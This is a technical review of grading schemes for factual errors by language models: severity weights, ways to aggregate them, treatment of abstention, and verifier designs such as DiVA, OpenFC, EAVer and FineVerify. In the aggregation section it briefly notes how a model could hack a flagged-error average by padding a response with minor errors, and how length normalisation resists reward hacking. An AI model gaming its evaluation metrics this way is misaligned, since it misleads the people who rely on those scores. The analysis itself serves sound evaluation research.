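W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines severity by an error's effect on the usability of a text. This is close to defining it by damage to understanding, but the weights are very different. MQM's default multipliers in *Preliminary Stage* are 0 for neutral issues, 1 for minor errors, 5 for major errors and 25 for severe errors. The European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation (2024) uses 50 for minor, 150 for major and 1,500 for critical errors. One error at the top level therefore counts as much as 25 minor errors under MQM's defaults, 30 under the Parliament's scheme, and 3 in the rubric of Xiao and colleagues.

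The choice of severity multipliers can reverse the ranking of two translations. If two translations are equally long, and one has a single major error while the other has four minor errors, the one with the major error ranks worse under MQM's defaults (5 penalty points to 4) but better under the Parliament's multipliers (150 to 200).

Neither institution's numbers measure how much worse one error is than another. *Preliminary Stage* states that an error can be critical in one project and minor in another, and expects the project manager to set the weights to suit the purpose of the translation. Research on factual errors rarely includes this step. *Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) uses the same grades of 1, 2 and 3 as Xiao and colleagues, but warns that they are annotation labels and not a calibrated measure of real-world risk. A benchmark can also avoid the problem by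 only ordering answers, as FGVeriBench does with its three ranks.

### From single errors to a whole response

Developers often need one score for an entire response, and published work uses conflicting rules to calculate it. Xiao and colleagues average the severity over all sentences, counting correct sentences as 0:

S = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

Here T is the number of sentences and h is the severity of each. Alqahtani and colleagues reuse the annotations Xiao and colleagues released, but average only over the errors the annotator flagged.

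For a five-sentence response with one major error, averaging over all sentences gives 3/5 = 0.6, near the bottom of the scale, while averaging over flagged errors gives 3/1 = 3, the highest possible score. The next table adds three other responses and two simpler rules.

| Response | Average over all sentences | Average over flagged errors | Sum | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sentences, 1 major error | 0.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
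| 10 sentences, 1 major error | 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 sentences, 3 minor errors | 0.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 sentences, 1 major and 2 minor errors | 1.0 | 1.67 | 5 | 3 |

Both averages have a serious flaw. The average over all sentences falls by half when the model adds five correct sentences, so padding hides the error, as it does when a score is the fraction of true claims. This average also treats one major error and three minor errors as equally bad. Adding correct sentences doesn't change the average over flagged errors, but adding two minor errors improves it from 3 to 1.67. A model trained to lower this average could do so by adding minor errors to a response that already contains a serious one.

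Xiao and colleagues divide by the number of sentences to prevent reward hacking through length. This concern is reasonable, because a plain sum penalizes a long response more than a short one of the same quality. Reporting only the worst error avoids both kinds of dilution but leaves out the number of errors. Reporting two numbers, such as the worst severity and the error count, would preserve more information than any single rule in the table.

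MQM divides the total penalty by the number of words and subtracts the result from 1. One severe error, with a penalty of 25, gives a score of 1 − 25/500 = 0.95 in a 500-word text and 0.975 in a 1,000-word text. *Preliminary Stage* warns that samples under 250 words are too short for this method, which would exclude many chatbot answers. The paper also notes that readers tolerate fewer errors per word as a text gets longer, so a constant rate does not match their judgement over a wide range of lengths.

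The same difficulty arises when researchers average over many responses. Jiang and colleagues report how often models hallucinate separately from how severely, but their average severity score includes refusals, which score 1. An average of 3 could come from a model that always makes tentative guesses at level 3, or from one that refuses half the time and writes elaborate fabrications at level 5 the other half. Averaging only the hallucinated responses would give the first model a 3 and the second a 5.

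### Where abstention belongs on the scale

An answer of "I don't know" contains no false claim, but it may not help the user. Grading schemes rank it anywhere from best to nearly worst.

Hong and colleagues call a refusal the ideal response and put it at level 1, which makes sense because their images never contain the answer. The rubric of Xiao and colleagues would also give a refusal its best score, 0, even if the image plainly showed the answer, because a refusal contains no false sentence.

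Somil and colleagues count a blank field as correct if the prescription does not contain the information, and as a miss if a human annotator could read the information there. A miss lowers the score, but less than a wrong answer does. Suppose a prescription has three readable fields and a model gets two of them right. If it leaves the third blank, its precision is 2/2 and its recall is 2/3, giving an F score of 0.80. If it fills in the third field wrongly, its precision also falls to 2/3, and the F score is 0.67.

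Chowdhury and colleagues let their fact-checking system answer "Unverifiable", but exclude those verdicts when they calculate its squared error, arguing that a lack of evidence is not a position between true and false. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the system returned "Unverifiable" for 49 of the 150 statements on its first attempt, so its average error of 1.3 covers only the other 101. Skipping the hardest cases can improve the score, as it can with FActScore, although here the verifier abstains rather than the model under test.

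In medicine, an omission can be close to the worst kind of error. Wu and colleagues calculated that recommending nothing at all had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the models they tested. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the models' severe errors. These results may overstate the problem, because the automatic grader often counted an action as omitted when the model had implied it without stating it. *IatroBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, avoids taking a single position on how severe omissions are by scoring harm from omissions separately from harm caused by bad advice. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for bad advice and 1.13 for omissions.

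How severely an abstention should be graded depends on whether the model could have found the answer. Somil and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 correctly left 93% of absent fields blank, compared with 79% for Claude Opus 5. But GPT-5.6 also left 22% of the readable but difficult fields blank, slightly more than the 20% for Claude Opus 5. A scheme that gave every blank the same grade would either reward GPT-5.6 for missing readable information or penalise it for correctly leaving absent fields blank.

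## How a verifier searches for evidence

A verifier needs the right answer to grade an error, and it usually has to look that answer up. DiVA, which Huang and colleagues published in January 2026, works in three stages. A language model searches for evidence, the same model compresses the record of the search, and a trained scoring layer turns the compressed record into a number, which therefore depends on what the model found and what it kept.

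### DiVA's search loop

The first stage is agentic search, in which a model decides what to look up, reads the results and decides whether to search again. Each turn has three steps:

1. **Think.** The model works out what it still needs to know and writes one query.
2. **Search.** It sends the query to one of two tools. The web tool returns the top ten snippets from Google, and the local tool returns three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.
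3. **Observe.** The results go into the model's context, and the next turn starts from there.

The loop ends when the model replies that it has enough information. Huang and colleagues ran it with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and trained neither to search for verification, which they list as a limitation.

They print the full record for the multi-hop question about *La costanza trionfante*, which asks for a famous bridge in the birthplace of the opera's composer. The candidate answers were "Ponte di Rialto", "Venice" and a sentence naming the Ponte Vecchio. The model made four searches:

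1. It asked the local tool for the composer of the opera. One passage, from the article on Antonio Vivaldi, listed the opera among his works of 1716. The model remarked that the result did not directly mention the composer, and decided to check.
2. It put almost the same query to the web tool, and two results named Vivaldi.
3. It searched the web for Vivaldi's birthplace and found Venice.
4. It searched the web for a famous bridge in Venice, found the Rialto Bridge, and stopped.

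The third query contains a name, and the fourth a city, that the question leaves out, so a single search would probably have failed.

No query mentions the Ponte Vecchio. A verifier that knows the right answer can reject a wrong one, but it may not be able to grade the error's severity. It would need another search or its own memory to tell that the Ponte Vecchio is a real bridge in another Italian city and not an invention.

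### Compressing the search record

Even this short search could return 33 snippets and passages, most of them irrelevant. Language models use information less reliably as their context grows, and Huang and colleagues trained the scoring layer on inputs of at most 1,024 tokens. The model therefore rereads the record once for each candidate answer and reduces it to a list of useful facts and relevant reasoning. For "Ponte di Rialto", the facts are that Vivaldi composed the opera, that he was born in Venice, and that the Rialto is the city's oldest and most famous bridge. DiVA ranked answers less accurately without this step.

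After compression, the scoring layer sometimes receives evidence to weigh and sometimes a judgement that the searching model has already made. The summary for the Ponte Vecchio contains the facts about Vivaldi, Venice and the Rialto, but not that the answer is wrong or that the bridge is in Florence. The scoring layer had to detect the mismatch itself, and it gave 0.44 to the Rialto, 0.35 to "Venice" and 0.21 to the Ponte Vecchio. In another published record, on the Roman god of the underworld, the summary for "Hades" includes the judgement that the answer is incorrect because Hades is the Greek god.

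### Whether DiVA scores each answer on its own

Huang and colleagues argue that DiVA can score an answer on its own, which matters because a user often has only one answer to check. Two details of the prompts complicate this claim.

The search prompt lists all the candidate answers and asks the model to determine their correct ranking, so the evidence for one answer can depend on which others are in the list. If the model had searched for Florence because of the Ponte Vecchio, the results would have gone into the record that it compresses for every candidate. The list had no visible effect on the Vivaldi record, where all four queries follow from the question. But DiVA might find different evidence for an answer, or score it differently, if it checked the answer alone instead of in a group of three. Huang and colleagues' test on long biographies is closer to the standalone case because they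 split each biography into claims and verified each claim individually.

The compression prompt contains only one answer, which fits the claim better, but it also requires the searching model to give a final verdict of "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Intermediate". If the scoring layer received that verdict, it could simply refine a grade that the searching model had already assigned. The scoring layer probably doesn't receive it, since Huang and colleagues describe the compressed record as facts and reasoning only, and their printed examples contain no verdict. However, the prompt requires reasoning that leads to the verdict, so the verdict can still shape the text that the scoring layer reads, as it may have done for "Hades".

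### Training a model to search

DiVA relies on the search skill its model already has. Two verifiers from September 2026 instead use models trained to decide when to search, what to search for and when to stop.

In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to check single claims by searching the web and opening pages, up to 30 times per claim. The model then gives the claim one of four labels: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough information. In the first stage of training, a larger search model worked through claims while GPT-5.1 reviewed its steps before they ran, correcting malformed queries and unjustified decisions to stop. Wang and colleagues kept 4,361 runs that reached the right verdict with more than three tool calls, and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate them.

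The second stage was reinforcement learning. A correct verdict earned a reward of 1, and an efficient search could add up to 0.15. A run with three or fewer calls got no bonus, so the model could not earn it by stopping immediately. For longer runs, the bonus halved with every two calls beyond the shortest successful run of more than three calls. If that run took five calls, a run with nine calls got a quarter of the full bonus.

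The finished OpenFC model made 9.07 calls per claim and averaged 70.39% accuracy on six benchmarks, up from 57.73% after the first stage. On one benchmark, the share of exactly repeated queries and page visits fell from 8.27% to 0.19%. Most of OpenFC's advantage over larger models came from the kinds of claims it had seen in training. On the three benchmarks that also supplied its training claims, it averaged 84%, compared with 74% for GPT-5.4 with web search. On the other three, OpenFC averaged 57% and GPT-5.4 averaged 56%.

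### EAVer: one search for several claims

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, apply the same idea to long answers, where checking every claim separately wastes searches. On one set of answers, earlier pipelines made between 36 and 104 searches per answer, and between 24% and 67% of the links they retrieved were repeats. EAVer instead works through an answer as follows:

1. It splits the answer into claims. To each claim it attaches a confidence level (high, medium or low) and a keyword for the main subject.
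2. It groups claims with the same keyword. Claims about Einstein's prize, birthplace and nationality would form one group.
3. If its confidence in every claim of a group is high, it judges the group from memory. Otherwise it searches for evidence about the group.
4. It condenses the search results into a short memo, which stays in its context so that it can use the same evidence for other claims.
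5. It labels each claim supported or unsupported.

The labels are binary, and "unsupported" covers both claims the evidence contradicts and claims it does not confirm. EAVer improves how a verifier gathers evidence, but it does not grade severity.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the training examples by working through answers with a live search tool. Its instructions included the correct claims and labels, but it had to reach each verdict through common knowledge or retrieved evidence. After automatic checks, 1,447 examples with 19,334 verdicts remained, and human experts passed 98% of a random sample. The automatic checks rejected any example that referred to the answer key, but they could not detect a memo worded to suit a label that Claude already knew. OpenFC's training avoids this risk because GPT-5.1 never saw the correct verdicts.

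### EAVer's accuracy and cost

Zheng and colleagues tested EAVer on two benchmarks, one from the same source as its training data and FaStFact-Bench, a human-labeled benchmark from a different source. The table compares EAVer with two models that did not search and two earlier methods that did. FIRE searches repeatedly for each claim. VeriFastScore searches once per sentence and used the fewest resources of the earlier methods. False support is the share of unsupported claims that a verifier labels supported. All scores are percentages.

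| Verifier | Searches per answer | Macro-F1, familiar benchmark | False support, familiar benchmark | Macro-F1, FaStFact-Bench | False support, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no search | 0 | 49.54 | 89.18 | 54.30 | 89.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 65.11 | 68.79 | 72.21 | 42.11 |
| FIRE | 37.69 | 63.40 | 64.00 | 69.32 | 48.13 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.62 | 70.55 | 38.28 | 64.99 | 36.32 |
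| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.14 | 73.43 | 41.57 | 74.05 | 35.87 |

EAVer has the highest Macro-F1 on both benchmarks and makes 80% fewer searches than VeriFastScore, although VeriFastScore accepted slightly fewer unsupported claims than EAVer on the familiar benchmark. The untrained Qwen3-8B accepted about 89% of unsupported claims, while EAVer, built on the same model, accepted 41.57% and 35.87% on the two benchmarks. The untrained model had no search tool, so this large improvement could come from the training, the access to evidence, or both.

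Two features of the test may inflate EAVer's score. Macro-F1 covers only the claims that match an entry on the annotators' list, so a claim that EAVer overlooks does not lower the score. EAVer's prompt also gives the approximate number of claims in the answer, which may help it split the answer as the annotators did.

Zheng and colleagues also retested the method on FaStFact-Bench with parts removed. Removing either the confidence check or the memos made the verifier search more and judge less accurately. The full version made 4.10 searches per answer. Without the confidence check, it made 7.65, and Macro-F1 fell from 74.05 to 72.19. Without memos, it made 5.72, and false support rose from 35.87% to 40.29%.

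### Correcting only the verdict words

The results in the table come from a model trained only to imitate Claude's examples. Zheng and colleagues then tried an optional stage of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and dispreferred outputs. The two outputs in a pair usually differ in many ways, so a model might learn to prefer a style of query or memo instead of the right verdict.

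To prevent this, they took runs in which EAVer had found sufficient evidence but had given a wrong verdict, and changed only the verdict. They also restricted the training calculation to the verdict words. For an input x and an output y, the model's score is

s(y) = Σₜ mₜ · log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token, and mₜ is 1 for the words "supported" and "unsupported" in a verdict and 0 for everything else. DPO raises this score for the corrected output relative to the original, so the queries and memos affect the verdict but receive no direct reward.

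Of the 794 pairs, 405 corrected a false "supported" and 389 a false "unsupported". This balance matters because a model trained only on the first kind could lower false support by rejecting everything. DPO had the largest effect on a version of EAVer built on Qwen2.5-7B. Its false support on the familiar benchmark fell from 38.51% to 34.16%, and its Macro-F1 rose from 71.77 to 72.31. DPO therefore made a modest difference compared with the first stage of training.

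### Why medium confidence was the worst

EAVer's accuracy does not rise steadily with its confidence. On the familiar benchmark, it judged 85.1% of high-confidence claims correctly, 67.3% of medium-confidence claims and 80.4% of low-confidence claims.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the cause is the kind of query each claim leads to. Low-confidence claims often contain rare names or technical terms, so the queries are narrow and the results match closely. Medium-confidence claims look familiar, so the model writes a broad query and gets pages that cover the right subject but do not settle the detail. In their example, the claim is that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. The pages mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and the verifier can easily confuse the two years.

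This explanation is plausible, but it rests on examples, and medium-confidence claims may be harder to verify. The Einstein claim is also nearly correct. If such claims are common in the medium group, EAVer is least reliable on small errors.

### Missing and irrelevant evidence

A wrong verdict may come from a failed search or from a failure to use what the search found. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by testing a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on 293 claims under two conditions. In the first, the model searched small collections built from the evidence that annotators had used. A single search supplied complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence. The model still got 62 of the 228 wrong, and in 56 of those cases it had the complete evidence. Methods that searched repeatedly used two to nine times as many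 model calls without a consistent gain.

In the second condition, the verifier searched all of Wikipedia or large archives of web pages. The accuracy of a single search fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, depending on the dataset. For the Wikipedia claims, nearly all of the loss came from claims that annotators had marked as having not enough information. In one dataset, the verifier got 24 of 34 such claims right with the small collection, but only 6 with the full one. Wikipedia has pages on the subjects of these claims, and the verifier usually responded with a firm verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the evidence justified those verdicts, so some may have been reasonable.

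They also tested an agent that, like DiVA's, chose its own searches. It made eight to eleven model calls per claim in the large collections. On 714 further Wikipedia claims it was 1.5 points less accurate than a single search, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In one dataset it found complete evidence for 48 of 66 claims but passed it on to the verdict step for only 43. DiVA's compression step could lose evidence in the same way. But most of these Wikipedia claims do not require a chain of searches, so the result is weak evidence about questions like the one on Vivaldi.

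Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 count how many of the three candidate answers the text retrieved by DiVA was relevant to. DiVA's accuracy dropped sharply when the text was relevant to none of them. Irrelevant results probably cause some of that drop, but obscure questions may also contribute, because they may be harder both to search for and to judge.

### Outdated sources

A relevant page can still give an outdated answer. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan et al., 2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June 2024 onwards to find facts that had changed, and turned them into questions. Models answered using retrieved passages, scoring 1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. When outdated passages appeared beside current ones, performance fell by at least 20%, even though the prompt gave every document's date and told the model to prefer recent information. Outdated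 passages alone did more harm than no relevant passage, because the models gave confident wrong answers instead of admitting they did not know.

Ouyang and colleagues tested question answering, not verification, but the problem also applies to DiVA, which combines live web results with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. If the answer to a question has changed since 2018, the two sources can contradict each other. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of DiVA's two models, had the lowest overall score of the three models in Ouyang and colleagues' main comparison, at 29.9%, against 51.7% for the best.

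OpenFC removes pages published after the claim and pages with no known date, so that the verifier does not judge an old claim by later events. This filter does not remove pages that were already out of date when someone made the claim.

### Reasoning that does not follow from the evidence

A verifier can also retrieve a good page and then ignore it. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for this in Search-R1, the system on which DiVA models its search loop. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether the model's reasoning after each search made proper use of the results. On multi-hop questions, Search-R1's reasoning did so 56% of the time, and the best system they tested reached only 59%. Search-R1 was better at deciding what to look up, with queries that followed from its preceding reasoning 82% of the time.

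Training can reduce the problem. When Xu and colleagues added a small reward for reasoning that used the retrieved text, the proportion of such reasoning rose from 61% to 70% on average across seven datasets, and exactly correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. DiVA uses general-purpose Qwen models instead of Search-R1, so its rate of using retrieved text may differ. The Vivaldi record does contain a mild case of the problem, in which the model overlooked the composer's name in the first results and searched again to find it.

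A verifier sometimes reasons correctly but gives a verdict that contradicts its reasoning. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The verifier retrieved a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions and reasoned that the claim was refuted, but then gave the verdict "supported". When they gave the same evidence to ten models, they found 27 cases, across eight of the models, in which every passage the model had assessed with confidence pointed against its verdict. In 19 of the 27, the passages pointed to the correct label. DiVA's scoring layer appears to receive the facts and the reasoning without the verdict word, which might protect it from this error, but Huang and colleagues did not test for it.

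## How evidence is turned into a graded score

After a verifier finds evidence, it has to turn the question, the answer and the evidence into a number. Researchers do this in at least four ways.

| Method | Input | Output | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written score | A prompt that asks for a score, such as 1 to 10 | The number the model writes | Many answers tie, and the choice of scale affects the result |
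| Expected score | A similar prompt, plus access to the model's token probabilities | The average of all possible scores, weighted by probability | Many commercial models hide the probabilities, and the average mixes doubt with severity |
| Averaged checks | A list of sub-questions, with evidence for each | The share of checks that the answer passes | A serious failure counts no more than a trivial one |
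| Scoring head | The question, the answer and compressed evidence | A number from a trained output layer | It needs training data, and the number has no fixed meaning |

### Written scores

The simplest method is to prompt the model for a number, which Huang and colleagues tested as a baseline for DiVA. After the search, the model writes an assessment of the answer and a score from 1 to 10. This needs no training, but the prompt doesn't define the levels, so it's left to the model whether a near miss gets a 3 or a 7. With the same search process, DiVA's trained scoring layer ranked answers more accurately on average.

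The range of the scale also affects how closely model scores agree with human scores. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They compared the average human score with the average model score using the intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 when two sets of scores are identical. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

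Agreement was much lower on the items from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with misconceptions. It was 0.565 on the 0–5 scale, 0.476 on 0–100 and 0.404 on 0–10. Because there were only 25 such items, the ranking of the three scales is uncertain, but agreement was weak on all of them. Li and colleagues also found that people and models disagreed most when an item depended on one or two specific details, such as a single factual claim. Short factual answers usually depend on such details.

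A longer scale doesn't necessarily produce finer scores. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models score the two answers in each pair separately. GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs on a nine-point scale and 20% on a 99-point scale. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the longer scale reduced ties, but only to 24% of pairs.

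### Expected scores

Before a model writes a score, it calculates a probability for every token it could write next. A written score normally keeps only the most likely token, but an expected score uses them all. Suppose a model scores two answers from 1 to 5. For one answer it gives a probability of 0.6 to "4" and 0.4 to "5", and for the other it gives 0.6 to "4" and 0.4 to "3". The written score is 4 for both, but the expected scores differ:

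0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4 and 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6.

Wang, Zhang and Choi compared expected scores with written scores on answer pairs where people had already chosen the better answer. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the models scored answers separately and without written reasoning, using the expected score raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Most of the gain came from breaking ties, since the two methods were about equally accurate on pairs where the written scores differed.

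Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, extend this idea to agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. Their verifier reads the records of two attempts at a task and scores both. The score of an attempt is

R(x, τ) = (1 / CK) · Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) · φ(v_g)

where

- x is the task and τ is the record of the attempt;
- C is the number of criteria, such as whether the attempt meets every requirement, and c is one of them;
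- K is the number of times the verifier repeats the evaluation, and k is one repetition;
- G is the number of score tokens, and v_g is the token for level g;
- p is the probability that the verifier gives to that token, and φ(v_g) is the token's numerical value.

The score tokens are letters because a number such as 17 may take more than one token. The formula treats each attempt separately, but the prompt contains two attempts, so the score of one can depend on the other.

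### What finer scales added

Kwok and colleagues tested the method on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier. They measured accuracy as how often the verifier scored a successful attempt higher than a failed one. Accuracy rose from 73.1% with one score token, where the score depends on that token's probability alone, to 77.5% with twenty. Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised accuracy from 74.7% to about 77.5%. Using three criteria together gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one of them.

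In one example of what a finer score can and cannot do, two agents each rewrote a slow database query, but only one properly checked that the new query gave the same results. The verifier compared the two attempts 100 times.

| Scoring method | Right attempt higher | Tie | Wrong attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

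The expected score removed every tie, but it introduced wrong orderings, which the written score did not have. It is still the better method if the developer must choose one attempt, since picking at random whenever written scores tied would have been right about 56 times. For grading severity, though, a small difference between two expected scores may be noise, so reporting a tie could be more accurate.

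Kwok and colleagues then used the method to choose among several attempts, with twenty levels, eight repetitions and three criteria:

- On Terminal-Bench V2, it raised the success rate from 83.1% for a single attempt to 86.5%. A perfect choice among the five attempts would have reached 92.1%.
- On SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, it raised the rate from 76.1% to 78.2%, out of a possible 84.4%.
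- On MedAgentBench, where agents work with simulated patient records, it raised the rate from 70.2% to 73.3%.

On RoboRewardBench, the verifier instead had to pick which of two robot videos showed more progress. It was right 87.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% for written scores from the same model.

Most of these tasks are not factual questions, and the first three benchmarks count only success or failure. The result most relevant to severity comes from another test on robot videos, which compared a model's scores with human ratings. Replacing written scores with expected scores, averaged over repeated evaluations, cut the average error from 1.11 to 0.72. This suggests that expected scores can be closer to human grades, although repeating the evaluations may account for part of the improvement.

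### Where expected scores fail

The method needs token probabilities, which Kwok and colleagues note are unavailable for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They instead pass GPT-5.5's written reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose probabilities they can read. This approach was right in 80.1% of comparisons, compared with 74.9% when GPT-5.5 wrote the scores itself.

Even when the probabilities are available, they may carry little information. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) report that they rise above 0.999 when a model writes its verdict in JSON, a structured data format. If one score on a 1–10 scale has a probability of 0.999, all the others together can move the expected score by at most 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, which leaves it almost identical to the written score.

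Written reasoning also narrows the spread of score probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o's average spread, with scores rescaled to 0 to 1, fell from 0.103 to 0.039 when it wrote an explanation before scoring. This is a problem for factuality verification, where a model often has to reason about evidence before it can judge an answer. However, Kwok and colleagues' verifier still benefits from the probabilities even though it analyses the attempts before scoring them, so the problem isn't always severe.

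An expected score also combines the severity of an error with the verifier's uncertainty. Suppose 5 means correct, 3 means a near miss and 1 means a fabrication. If a treaty's date is one year off and the verifier assigns all its probability to 3, the expected score is 3. If the verifier can't determine whether the treaty is real or invented, it might assign half its probability to 5 and half to 1, and the expected score would still be 3.

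### Averaged checks

A verifier can also break the judgement into smaller ones and let a formula produce the score. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FINEVERIFY*, do this for questions with several conditions. FActScore splits the answer into claims, but FineVerify splits the question into requirements that a correct answer must meet. It then searches for evidence on each requirement and labels it supported, contradicted or not found. The score is

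s = (1/m) · Σᵢ φ(jᵢ)

where m is the number of requirements, jᵢ is the label for requirement i, and φ converts the label to a number. In the main experiments, φ is 1 for "supported" and 0 for the other two labels. An answer that meets four of five requirements therefore scores 0.8.

FineVerify generates up to four candidate answers. It stops early if one scores 1 and otherwise returns the highest-scoring candidate. Zhao and colleagues tested it on four benchmarks of questions that require long searches. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

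| Benchmark | GPT-5-mini, one attempt | GPT-5-mini, FineVerify | Gemini 3 Flash, one attempt | Gemini 3 Flash, FineVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 49.5 | 60.5 | 60.5 | 66.5 |
| DeepSearchQA | 70.5 | 77.0 | 84.0 | 90.0 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 45.0 | 53.0 | 56.0 | 60.0 |
| GAIA-Search | 76.6 | 81.3 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| All questions | 59.2 | 67.4 | 71.3 | 76.9 |

Most of this gain comes from having four candidates to choose from. When the same model gave each candidate one overall score for how many requirements the evidence supported, accuracy was 64.7% for GPT-5-mini and 75.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Explicit checks added 2.7 and 1.7 percentage points, respectively. The BrowseComp-Plus figures come from a sample in which Zhao and colleagues had corrected ten errors that FineVerify helped them find.

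The formula mattered less than the checks, as long as missing evidence was not scored the same as support. Giving "not found" half credit changed accuracy by at most half a point on the two benchmarks where Zhao and colleagues tried it. Giving it full credit cut GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 60.5% to 50.5%. When the model read the list of labels and gave its own overall score, it did as well as the formula on BrowseComp-Plus and slightly worse on DeepSearchQA.

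FineVerify is good at finding an answer that meets every requirement, but its score is a poor measure of how wrong the other answers are. Zhao and colleagues examined five wrong answers each from GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The GPT-5-mini answers passed 26 of 60 checks, and the Gemini 3 Flash answers passed 67 of 83. A wrong answer can score highly because it shares many properties with the right one, even if it names a different person or place.

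For example, suppose the question about the famous bridge in Vivaldi's birthplace has two requirements: the answer must be a famous bridge, and it must be in the city where the composer was born. The Ponte Vecchio in Florence meets only the first and a little-known bridge in Venice meets only the second, so both score 0.5. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some requirements may matter more than others and suggest weighting them in future work. Weights would not help with a question that has only one requirement, because its score could only be 0 or 1.

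### DiVA's scoring head

In its third stage, DiVA gives a language model the question, one answer and the compressed evidence for that answer. The model converts this text into a long list of numbers, which it normally uses to calculate the probability of each possible next token. To get a score without generating text, DiVA adds a scoring head, a small output layer that multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The score can take any value on a continuous scale, so two answers are unlikely to tie.

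The weights in the new layer have no useful values at first, so the scoring head needs training. Huang and colleagues also adjust the language model beneath it using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For a 4,000 × 4,000 table of weights, LoRA can represent the correction as the product of a 4,000 × 8 table and an 8 × 4,000 table, so training adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The finished scorer takes up little more storage than the base model, which DiVA also uses to search.

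### How Huang and colleagues build training pairs

Training a scorer directly would require many answers with a reliable severity score. Huang and colleagues avoid this because such labels are expensive and it is hard to design a universal standard for them. They argue that it is easier to say which of two answers is more factual, and build their training data from such comparisons. The questions come from Natural Questions, which are mostly general, and HotpotQA, which are multi-hop. For each question, they take five steps:

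1. They generate several different answers.
2. A strong language model compares each answer with a reference answer and gives it a quality label.
3. They randomly sample pairs in which one answer has a better label than the other.
4. The judge looks at each pair again to verify that the preferred answer really is more factual.
5. They run DiVA's search and compression stages to attach evidence to both answers.

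The judge has the reference answer, but DiVA has none when a user asks a new question, so the scoring head has to learn to reproduce the judge's preference from the evidence.

Each step can introduce errors. The second check can catch a careless label, but if the reference is incomplete, a correct answer missing from it can look wrong both times. If the search misses the deciding fact, the evidence won't show why one answer is better, and the scoring head might learn to rely on superficial differences between the answers.

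### The margin ranking loss

During training, a loss function measures how badly the scoring head handles each pair. DiVA uses a margin ranking loss:

L = max(0, m − (f(x, y₊, t₊) − f(x, y₋, t₋)))

where

- L is the loss, which training tries to reduce;
- x is the question;
- y₊ is the more factual answer and y₋ is the less factual one;
- t₊ and t₋ are the compressed search records for those answers;
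- f is the score that DiVA gives to an answer;
- m is the margin, the smallest gap that training accepts between the two scores. Huang and colleagues set it to 0.1.

If the better answer scores at least 0.1 higher than the other, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect on training. Otherwise, training raises the better answer's score relative to the other's.

The scores that Huang and colleagues published for the question about the Roman god of the underworld show how this works. DiVA gave 0.5409 to "Dis Pater", 0.4580 to "Pluto" and 0.2188 to "Hades", which is the correct order according to the annotators. These scores come from the finished verifier, but they give the following losses if treated as training pairs:

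| Better answer | Worse answer | Gap | Loss at margin 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dis Pater, 0.5409 | Pluto, 0.4580 | 0.0829 | 0.1 − 0.0829 = 0.0171 |
| Pluto, 0.4580 | Hades, 0.2188 | 0.2392 | 0 |
| Dis Pater, 0.5409 | Hades, 0.2188 | 0.3221 | 0 |

The first pair is in the right order but has a small loss because the gap is less than 0.1. If DiVA had swapped these two scores, the loss would have been 0.1 + 0.0829 = 0.1829. The other two pairs have no loss, so widening their gaps would bring no benefit.

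### Why the gap is not a measure of severity

The margin is 0.1 for every pair, whether the worse answer has a slight flaw or is a complete fabrication. Training therefore trains DiVA to rank answers, but not to make the gap between their scores match the difference in severity. The loss also depends only on score differences between answers to the same question, so it does not ensure that scores are comparable across questions.

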